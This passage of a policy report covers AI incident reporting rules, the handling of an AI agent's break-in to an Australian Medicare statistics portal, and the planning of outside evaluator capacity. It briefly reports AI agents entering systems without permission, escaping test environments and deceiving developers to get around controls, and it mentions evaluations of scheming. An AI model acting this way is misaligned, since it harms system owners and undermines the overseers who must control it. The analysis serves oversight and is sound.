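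Mandatory reporting would fix some of this, but officials would still need to measure how much AI systems are used. American regulators require companies to report crashes involving driverless cars. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Waymo also put more cars on the road. The crash rate fell by more than a third if its cars drove five times as far in 2025, but rose by more than half if they drove only twice as far.

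News counts can provide a minimum for how much harm occurred, once someone has removed duplicates and checked the allegations. They can also help show a trend if the share of harms recorded stays about the same and someone can estimate exposure. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range for either harm or exposure is wider than a factor of 100 and experts can't narrow it.

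### Confidential exchanges and emergency teams

Some incidents never reach the news because the people involved tell only those they trust. MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, launched an AI incident-sharing scheme in 2024. Organisations submit reports, and MITRE shares anonymised information with other contributors. The Frontier Model Forum, funded by its member companies, has an agreement that lets developers exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats.

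Computer emergency response teams are much older than organisations set up to track AI incidents. Governments, universities and companies run them to handle cyberattacks and software flaws and to warn the owners of affected systems. When an AI agent breaks into a network, the local team may be the only body that can respond within hours, though it may never have examined an agent's reasoning or dealt with a frontier AI developer.

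The number of AI incidents that MITRE, the Forum and the emergency teams handle is unconfirmed. A ministry should ask each of them for a figure and whether it would send warnings directly to the ministry. An alert that goes only to other AI developers would not help a hospital whose network an AI agent is about to enter.

Near misses are an important gap in AI incident reporting. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require the investigation of near misses under a no-blame principle. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. If an agent escapes a test environment and someone stops it before it does damage, other developers could learn almost as much from this as from a successful attack, but they may never hear of it.

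### What developers must report, and when

Laws can require developers to report incidents they would prefer to keep private. The main duties differ in what triggers a report and how quickly the developer must send it:

| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, any appropriate authority | In force |
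| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, according to the governor's office in 2025 | New York State | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities | Delayed until December 2027 or August 2028 |

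Under the enacted text of SB 53, available from Counsel Stack, a developer's report need only give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies for reporting, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must review developers' reports and may review the public's. Its reporting portal is already open, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

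Developers must report only "critical safety incidents", which are narrowly defined. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which generally means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The only category that does not require actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

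The Hugging Face attack killed and injured nobody, so it would not count as a reportable loss of control. OpenAI might have had to report it under the deception category, but that would depend on what the agents did to OpenAI's monitoring and how much they increased catastrophic risk. An earlier version of SB 53 covered more incidents, but legislators answered opponents' concerns partly by limiting some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

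Newsom's September order asked for a definition of reportable incidents that includes loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The report published in November proposes wider reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, CalMatters reported. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with legislators to put "full incident reporting" into law. The wider definition may matter more than the shorter deadline, because a developer has no deadline if an incident falls outside the law.

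The number of incident reports California has received does not appear to be public. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law, but requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised, aggregated report each year from 1 January 2027. A first annual report showing no incidents would be as hard to interpret as the missing bias audits in New York City.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the same gap will exist in New York. Legislators amended the act after the governor's office announced the 72-hour deadline, so planners should check the final text before relying on that figure.

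The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is broader in some ways. It includes serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems have two days to report such a disruption, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. But the definition, like most of California's, requires harm to have occurred, so providers would not have to report a near miss.

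An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports on models and on high-risk systems go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. One failure in a model could therefore appear as several unrelated incidents in the products built on it.

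Most other governments have less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 105 records on serious-incident reporting. Of these, 78 recorded the absence of a rule, and 27 recorded a requirement or recommendation for some kind of reporting. Australia had 45 provisions across the study's four areas of AI governance, but only two concerned serious incidents.

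### From the Medicare portal to the prime minister's office

This gap affected Australia in 2026. On 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It retrieved public and non-public data and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

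Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) adds the meeting on 1 September. All dates here are Australian:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---:|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
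| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister and does not mention it | 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
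| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity officials know | 92 |

More than half of the 92 days passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. Services Australia had not noticed it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A reporting channel could not have helped before anyone noticed the breach, but a body responsible for passing on warnings might have. After the Hugging Face attack became public in July, it could have asked developers to search their logs for similar behaviour and told governments what traces to look for.

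The 29 days between OpenAI's internal record of the incident and its email show most clearly that Australia lacked a dedicated desk to which OpenAI had to report. OpenAI used a public inbox meant for tips about security flaws, and described the incident as a "security vulnerability". If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of 12 August, the Australian government would have known by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 48-hour deadline would have meant a report by 14 August.

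However, California's proposed deadline might not have helped Australia. SB 53 requires reports to Californian or other appropriate authorities, but does not explicitly require a developer to notify a foreign government whose computers its agent has entered. The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to other state bodies and the federal government, but the law does not list foreign governments as recipients. Australia would need its own reporting duty or an agreement with California or the US federal government.

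The Australian government took another nine days to pass the warning on internally. Services Australia's cybersecurity team checked the inbox once a day, and an email that arrived at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday went unread until Friday afternoon. The team then spent several days checking that the vulnerability was real. Some of that delay was reasonable, because a public inbox receives mistakes and hoaxes. But the team could have told the national cybersecurity officials on Friday that OpenAI had reported a breach and that it was verifying the report. Albanese later said that three other government systems might have been affected, and their owners needed time to check.

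The Australian government did not announce a taskforce to investigate the breach until 25 September, 98 days after it happened. The taskforce's remit included why nobody had detected the breach and whether OpenAI was criminally liable.

### How to assess an incident body

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists five yes-or-no criteria for a national reporting system: an official channel, a legal duty to report, explicit coverage of near misses, formal arrangements for sharing information, and published official records of specific incidents handled since 2024. California clearly meets the first two and has some arrangements for sharing information. Its law covers one dangerous precursor, deception, but not near misses generally, and no record of a handled report appears to be public.

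This is a useful first check, but a body could meet every criterion and still work badly. Services Australia had an official inbox, but the message took a day and a half to reach a human. Officials can learn more by testing how the body performs.

Assessors could test an incident body's coverage by listing incidents that came to light through lawsuits, company disclosures or foreign governments, then asking the body when it first learned of each. For example, Google acknowledged in September 2026 that its Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems without permission in May. An incident body that first heard of this from the news had no working channel to Google. The test can't include incidents that remain secret everywhere, so a perfect score wouldn't prove that coverage is complete.

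A body that relies only on developers' automatic monitoring will miss cases too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A body therefore needs a channel for reports from customers, victims and employees, and enough staff to read those reports.

An official can easily test whether a body detects duplicates by submitting a reworded description of a known incident and checking whether the body links it to the existing record. How reports should be grouped depends on what the records are for. If one model failure harms customers of five companies, a victim support service needs five records, while an engineer looking for the cause needs to see that they belong together. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that suggests which existing incidents a new report resembles.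 A human should still decide whether to merge them, since wrongly merging two failures could hide one of them.

A single average for delay is of little use because it combines several stages. An assessor should record when the event happened, when the developer noticed it, when the report arrived, when a person read it and when the first warning went out. Australia could have seen from these dates that handling incoming reports faster could save a day or two, while better detection could save weeks. An assessor would also learn more from sending a realistic test report late on a Friday than from a promise of 24-hour cover.

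Triage, or deciding which reports need attention first, can use up a small team's time even when serious incidents are rare. For example, a body might receive 200 reports a week, four of them serious. If its first screening catches 90% of the serious reports but also flags 10% of the others, about 23 will need closer examination. At two person-days each, this work alone would require more than nine full-time people. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) identifies triage as one of the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which suggests that the office is hiring people who know the subject, though the size of its AI team is unconfirmed.

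Investigators often need the power to obtain logs to establish what caused an incident. They may need to see the instructions an agent received, the actions it took, its permissions and any changes the company made afterwards. SB 53's reporting section doesn't require developers to provide any of this information and gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand it. The office may have to rely on the developer's short description or on other state powers. A better law would let the office order a developer to preserve logs as soon as a report arrives, because some records may otherwise be lost before anyone decides whether to investigate.

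Logs can contain users' private conversations, so an investigator also needs rules on what it may collect and how long it may keep the data. Sidhu and colleagues warn that replacing names with codes does not always prevent someone from identifying the people involved.

Developers may also fear that reporting an incident will help somebody sue them. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal to adapt two aviation principles to the EU's AI rules: separating incident reporting from liability and creating independent investigation authorities. This could make companies more candid, but total immunity would go too far because a negligent developer could escape responsibility by reporting the incident. A compromise would bar prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from other records.

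The issue matters now in California, where the attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November and also has a role under SB 53 in passing incident reports to other authorities. A developer deciding how much to write in a voluntary report could reasonably worry about who will read it.

Finally, an incident body has to protect confidential information while still warning others about risks. Under SB 53, only staff who need the information can see reports about internal use of models, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before they share an incident report. Because there are so few frontier developers, a description of the model or the test may reveal the company, but a useful warning can often leave those details out. After the Medicare breach, for example, officials could have told other agencies which kind of reporting interface to check and withheld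 the names of the portal and the developer until Services Australia had fixed the flaw.

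## How developers' conduct changes the picture

An outside evaluator can lose most of its usable capacity without losing any staff, because developers decide who may examine their models, when and on what terms. Between September and December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made new arrangements with METR, Apollo Research and several other evaluators. By December, a capacity map finished on 1 September would have been missing all of these arrangements.

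### From September's pledges to November's contracts

In September 2026 Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment of its models and safety practices. On 12 September Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Both companies planned to embed evaluators, who would work inside the company for a period instead of testing a nearly finished model from outside.

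At the end of the month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported that President Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding". Evaluators can't use it to compel access, so a planner should treat it as a sign of future demand for evaluations and record access only when a developer has signed a contract.

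The contracts took longer, partly because of disagreements over publication. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Constantin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. On 14 October METR proposed its own terms, including private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

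OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each assessor will do. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved version of a model in training, and reinforcement learning is training in which a model learns from rewards.

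| Evaluator and developer | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, by six employees | Company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | More limited than METR's | Needs Anthropic's approval |
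| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers; six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints and training data; staff OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of monitoring | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring records from that run | After redaction |
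| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approved in advance | After redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR's access at Anthropic is close to what Altman promised, while its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. An official who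 entered Altman's promise in a map would have had to downgrade the entry 65 days later.

Access can also improve quickly. For a review in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key Anthropic employees. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw five passages withheld from the public, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. By October, six METR employees were working with company hardware, so an assessment made that spring would have understated what METR could examine.

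Contracts also end. If Apollo's four months began on the day of the announcement, they will end by mid-March 2027, and no law requires OpenAI to renew the contract. Every access entry in a map therefore needs an expiry date.

Developers have good reasons for limiting access. Anthropic says that some of the information behind its safety decisions could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can also be a weak point in a developer's security. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in the first, and systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems in the second. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships,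 and that assessors can ask to meet employees who aren't on the approved list. Some caution is reasonable in a first agreement of this kind.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A new training method, for example, may give a company its lead and also cause its model to cheat. If the developer alone decides what to withhold, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting a trade secret or hiding a danger.

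A government could give qualified evaluators a legal right to examine unreleased models and training records and to hold private interviews. It would have to pay for secure facilities and background checks, and it would share the blame if secrets leaked. A foreign developer might also prefer to keep its models out of a small country's market. That country could write access terms into its contracts when it buys AI services, but these would cover only the models it buys.

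### Commitments that planners cannot see

On 9 October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, but it didn't name them for another 38 days. During that time, a planner working from public documents could have counted six Apollo evaluators as free when Apollo was about to commit them to OpenAI. Anthropic said in October it was in early discussions with several other organisations, but named only Hugging Face.

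Developers sometimes answer direct questions about outside testing. Future of Life Institute (2025) asked them by questionnaire which outsiders had tested their models before release. For o3, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs, and said it had given assessors early versions as well as final candidates. But METR was concerned about how little time it had to test o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A map entry recording only that testers had access before release would have been accurate but misleading, because it would have left out how little time they had.

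Governments could require developers and evaluators to report each engagement within five days of signing, including the number of staff, the dates and any limits on publication. The reports would have to cover unpaid work, or METR's would be missing. The start of an engagement can reveal that a new model is nearly ready, so the agency collecting the reports would probably need to keep individual entries secret and publish only totals. Even then, a leak could help a competitor, and small evaluators would have more paperwork.

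### Embedded teams and the evaluators left over

Embedding evaluators could improve assessments of Anthropic and OpenAI but leave fewer evaluators for everyone else. METR's six people at Anthropic are at least 12% of its staff, which CNBC put at fewer than 50. Apollo's six at OpenAI are 30% to 40% of its staff, if it still has the 15 to 20 people it had in January 2026. At 20 working days a month, they will work 480 person-days there. The invented Tarnwick Labs could complete six full cyber evaluations in the same number of person-days.

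Apollo also tests models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, dated 9 July 2026. A ministry hoping to hire Apollo in early 2027 should ask whether the people who do this work will also be on the embedded team, which is unconfirmed.

If each of the six signatories of the White House accord embedded a team of six, they would need 36 evaluators. Published figures put the combined staff of METR and Apollo at about 70 at most, including some managers and administrators. The companies could use large consultancies instead, as Anthropic has done with Accenture. That would avoid drawing on the nonprofits' staff but create a conflict of interest, because Anthropic pays Accenture for the work. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic itself says that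 pooled or government funding would be better.

Embedding may also make each evaluator more productive. A team that already knows a company's systems doesn't have to negotiate access and learn the tools again for every model. Regularly scheduled work is also easier to staff. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses companies rather than individual models, and METR intends to repeat it periodically rather than tie it to model releases.

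Some embedded work isn't an independent check. The main readers of Goodfire's work will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. A planner should count the people Goodfire sends to OpenAI as unavailable for other work, but should not count what they do there as an independent assessment.

Governments could recover some of the lost capacity by asking to read the embedded teams' confidential reports, which might save them from running the same tests. But developers might tell the teams less if they expected a regulator to read everything. A government could promise to use the reports only for safety decisions, not to impose fines, but it would then need other evidence to punish a company that had broken the law.

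### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on a developer's staff to find the right records and explain how its systems work. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees, whom the press named as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They worked on teams concerned with safety and making models follow human intentions. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni said he had also worked on the investigation.

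OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 9 October OpenAI said it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in an open letter. It said that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns and that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

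The former employees called the stated reason a pretext and alleged that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that he was told in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He said he had never shared the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI declined to discuss the details, so an outsider can't tell which account is right. Any company that holds dangerous or private information has to enforce rules about sharing it. But evaluators lost an experienced contact whichever account is right, and the three warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking. Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissal as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but METR was one of the four assessors OpenAI named in November.

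The November terms make informal contact harder, though. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. He is in a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support his account of how limited the access is.

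A legislature could protect employees who speak privately to an approved evaluator, provided they use a secure channel and share only what the assessment needs. The developer would lose some control over its secrets, and somebody would have to decide difficult cases in which an employee shared too much. An easier precaution is for evaluators to agree on at least two contacts at each developer, so that one person's departure doesn't delay an investigation.

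### New employers, new owners

People also leave by choice. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists 18 writers and advisers, and its notes give new employers for six of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, the funder Coefficient Giving (which hired two), California's Office of Emergency Services and the Ada Lovelace Institute. They are policy specialists, not model testers, so this is only indirect evidence about evaluators' staff.

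An evaluator who joins a developer is no longer available for independent work, while one who moves to a state agency may add to the government's own expertise. If an evaluator joins a funder, planners need to know whether that person will help decide on grants to a former employer.

An evaluator's independence can change even when none of its staff change jobs. Paul Christiano, the husband of one Hugging Face investigator, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company. That was 24 days after METR's last visit to OpenAI. An August entry on the evaluator's independence would have been correct at the time, but anyone planning a second investigation in October would have needed a new one.

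A takeover can change a whole team's position at once. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. If the sale had gone ahead, Goodfire's researchers would have kept their skills, but their work on OpenAI's models would have become first-party assessment, and OpenAI's competitors would probably have stopped giving them access. If a security company bought Tarnwick, Tarnwick might remain independent of developers A, B and C, but the new owner could move its eight evaluators to work for corporate customers who pay more.

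A government can require the evaluators it contracts with to report changes of ownership and key staff within a few days, and can reserve the right to end the contract. These clauses may make it harder for evaluators to attract investors. Cooling-off periods, which OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessments includes, can keep people from moving straight between an evaluator and a developer, but if the periods are too long, good people may refuse to become evaluators.

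### When releases come together

Developers choose their own release dates, and these often fall close together. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model*. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later, AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI then launched GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the next day, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. An evaluator given 10 to 14 days' notice of each release would have had to test both models in each pair at almost the same time.

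The number of evaluators needed at a peak is

N = r × w / d

where r is the number of models that arrive together, w is the work in person-days for each model, and d is the number of working days of access. With Tarnwick's figure of 80 person-days for a full cyber evaluation, this gives:

| Models at once | Working days of access | Evaluators needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 12 |
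| 3 | 10 | 24 |
| 3 | 5 | 48 |

The figure in the last row is about equal to METR's whole staff, and it covers only one kind of test. The formula is also optimistic, because some tests take a fixed time no matter how many people work on them.

A yearly average would hide the effect of when developers give evaluators access to their models. Suppose developers release 12 models a year, each needing 80 person-days of testing, and give evaluators 20 working days of access to each one before release. A country with four evaluators, each working 240 days a year, has exactly the 960 person-days required. If one model arrives each month, the team can test all 12. If three arrive together at the start of each quarter, the team can test only one of the three. It completes four evaluations in the year and has no unreleased model to test for the other eight months.

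A single release can also occupy teams in several fields. For GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated outside assessments of deception, cyberattacks, long tasks done without human help, and the planning of laboratory work. Planners should therefore estimate peak demand separately for each field.

Pauses and cancellations disrupt plans in the other direction. In late September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its latest models after agents had probed government websites, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It also cancelled the release of Astra 6.1, which it had found unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions, and launched GPT-6.1 Sol instead. An evaluator who had kept October free for Astra 6.1 might have had nothing to test. These decisions were sensible on safety grounds, but they mean that a booking can disappear with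 little warning.

A ministry can pay retainers to have evaluators available when demand peaks. In the example above, testing three models at once takes 12 evaluators, eight more than the country has. If each cost $250,000 a year, the extra eight would cost $2 million a year. They would have no unreleased model to test for two-thirds of the time, but could use those months to improve their tests and practise on public models. A cheaper retainer would let them work for other clients until the ministry called, but those clients are likely to want them in the same weeks. The ministry should ask how many other retainers cover the same people.

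Giving evaluators 20 working days of access instead of 10 might be better value, because it halves the number needed at a peak. Most of the burden falls on the developer, which may have to delay a release while its competitors go ahead. A rule requiring all developers to give longer access would remove much of this disadvantage.

### Keeping the map current

Official procedures move much more slowly than model releases. SB 813 gave California almost 16 months after signing to write its criteria for verification organisations, and Newsom's order cut this to under eight. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol within 82 days, about 41 days apart. At that pace, it would release five or six more models between the signing and the new deadline of 1 May 2027, compared with about 11 under the original deadline. Criteria based on today's tests may be out of date by the time officials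 publish them.

A map's entries also go out of date. If each organisation has an 8% chance every month of a change that makes its entry wrong, the share of entries still correct after t months is 0.92^t, or about 72% after four months, 61% after six and 37% after a year. The 8% is only an assumption. The Austrian institute took four months to publish the February figures from its survey of notified bodies. If a similar survey of AI evaluators took as long, then at this rate more than a quarter of its entries would be wrong on publication day.

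Asking everyone more often would use up evaluators' time. An agency could instead recheck an entry whenever one of these events occurs:

- a developer signs, changes or ends an access agreement
- an evaluator commits staff to an embedded team or a new investigation
- a lead evaluator or a developer's main contact leaves
- an evaluator gets a new owner or a major new funder
- a developer announces, pauses or cancels a major release

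Someone has to watch for these events and make the calls. If an agency followed 40 organisations and each had three such events a year, it would handle 120 rechecks. At half a day each, that is 60 working days, or about a quarter of one person's year. The agency would still miss changes that stay confidential, so it should also call a few randomly chosen organisations each month. The share of their entries found to be wrong would give the agency a measured error rate to replace the assumed 8%.

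## Combining the evidence into an estimate of the shortfall

A ministry that wants to require outside tests of every frontier model needs to know how much of that work would go undone. It can draw on market surveys, system cards, questionnaires, joint test reports, registers and audit records, but no single source is enough for an estimate. The ministry should decide in advance which evidence to use for each part of the calculation.

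### A procedure in seven steps

| Step | Most useful evidence | What to believe if sources disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the task | The planned legal duty; records of similar work | Time that finished evaluations took, over estimates of how long one should take |
| 2. Merge the lists | Market surveys, system cards, joint test reports, registers | Nothing yet: keep every name |
| 3. Remove duplicates | Company numbers; names of specialists | Company numbers, over trading names |
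| 4. Verify claims | Past reports, clients' confirmation, practical tests | A finished report, over an organisation's description of itself |
| 5. Subtract conflicts and missing access | Contracts, accounts, staff's previous employers | A signed contract, over a public promise |
| 6. Compare with demand | Developers' release dates and notice periods | Past releases, over announced plans |
| 7. Set a date for revision | End dates of contracts and access agreements | The most recent dated evidence |

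The first step needs a specific definition, such as "test an unreleased model's ability to carry out a cyberattack, with four weeks of access, and give the ministry an unredacted report", because "evaluate frontier models" is too vague. This definition excludes organisations that only review company policies and those whose contracts forbid them to share findings with a government.

The merged lists can both be right, even though they will seem to contradict each other. DSIT's 524 firms sell any kind of assurance, while the system cards mapped in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* name only the few outside evaluators that developers chose to work with, so averaging the two counts would be meaningless. For the cyber task, the ministry should start with the organisations named in the cards, which have at least worked on a frontier model, and treat them as a minimum. It can then search the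 market survey for more candidates.

Most candidates will probably fail the checks. Adan and colleagues kept only 12 of more than 200 candidate sources, although they were looking for well-documented projects rather than available teams.

### Estimating how many organisations are missing

Even a merged list will leave some organisations out. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals, and they often solve it with mark and recapture. They catch some animals, mark them, release them and later catch another group. They then use the share of marked animals in the second group to estimate what share of the population they caught the first time.

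Two lists of evaluators can take the place of the two catches. Suppose list A, from system cards and joint test reports, has 40 names, and list B, from a search of universities and professional bodies, has 30. Twelve names are on both. (These lists are invented, as are the variations on them below.) List A contains 12 of the 30 organisations on list B, or 40%, so it probably contains about 40% of the whole field. If 40 organisations are 40% of the field, the total is

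40 × 30 / 12 = 100

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the same formula for two sources of death records. The official has seen 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 of an estimated 100 organisations, so about 42 are on neither list.

The formula works only under certain conditions, which Hammond, van der Heijden and Smith (2023), in *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures*, set out for official statistics. For evaluators, they would be:

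- no organisation opens or closes between the two lists
- the official recognises every organisation that is on both
- on at least one list, every organisation has the same chance of appearing
- being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other
- neither list includes organisations that don't do the work

If the last condition fails, the estimate is too high. Suppose ten names on list A and five on list B have never tested a model, and none of them is on both lists. Removing them lowers the estimate to 30 × 25 / 12, or about 63. The official should therefore verify the names before using the formula.

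Missed matches also inflate the result. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities* warns of this problem in Cambodia, where researchers may have counted some children twice without realising it. If three of the 12 shared evaluators use different names on the two lists and the official doesn't notice, the estimate rises to 40 × 30 / 9, or about 133.

The method has been applied to organisations before. Beręsewicz, Cherniaiev and Pater (2021), in *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data*, estimated how many Polish employers had at least one vacancy. They combined a database from public employment offices with a commercial job site, removed employers outside the target group and matched the rest by their identifiers. They concluded that the official survey's figure was about 10–15% too low, mainly because some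 employers did not respond or under-reported their vacancies.

Beręsewicz and colleagues had to adjust for negative dependence, meaning that employers on one list were less likely to be on the other. Without an adjustment, negative dependence makes the estimate too high. A ministry would probably have this problem if it paired DSIT's survey with system cards, because the survey left out the nonprofits that do much of the testing reported in the cards.

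With most other pairs of lists, the estimate is more likely to be too low. Anyone compiling a list of evaluators will think of METR, and few will think of a three-person university group. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* notes that unequal chances of being listed create positive dependence between lists. Suppose the field really has 140 organisations, of which 20 are well known:

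| Invented example | True number | On list A | On list B | On both | Two-list estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Well known | 20 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| Little known | 120 | 24 | 20 | 4 | 120 |
| All together | 140 | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 |

The lists are the same size as before and share the same number of names, but the estimate of 100 is 40 organisations too low. Eight of the 12 shared names are well-known organisations that were likely to be on both lists. They make the overlap larger, so the lists look more complete than they are.

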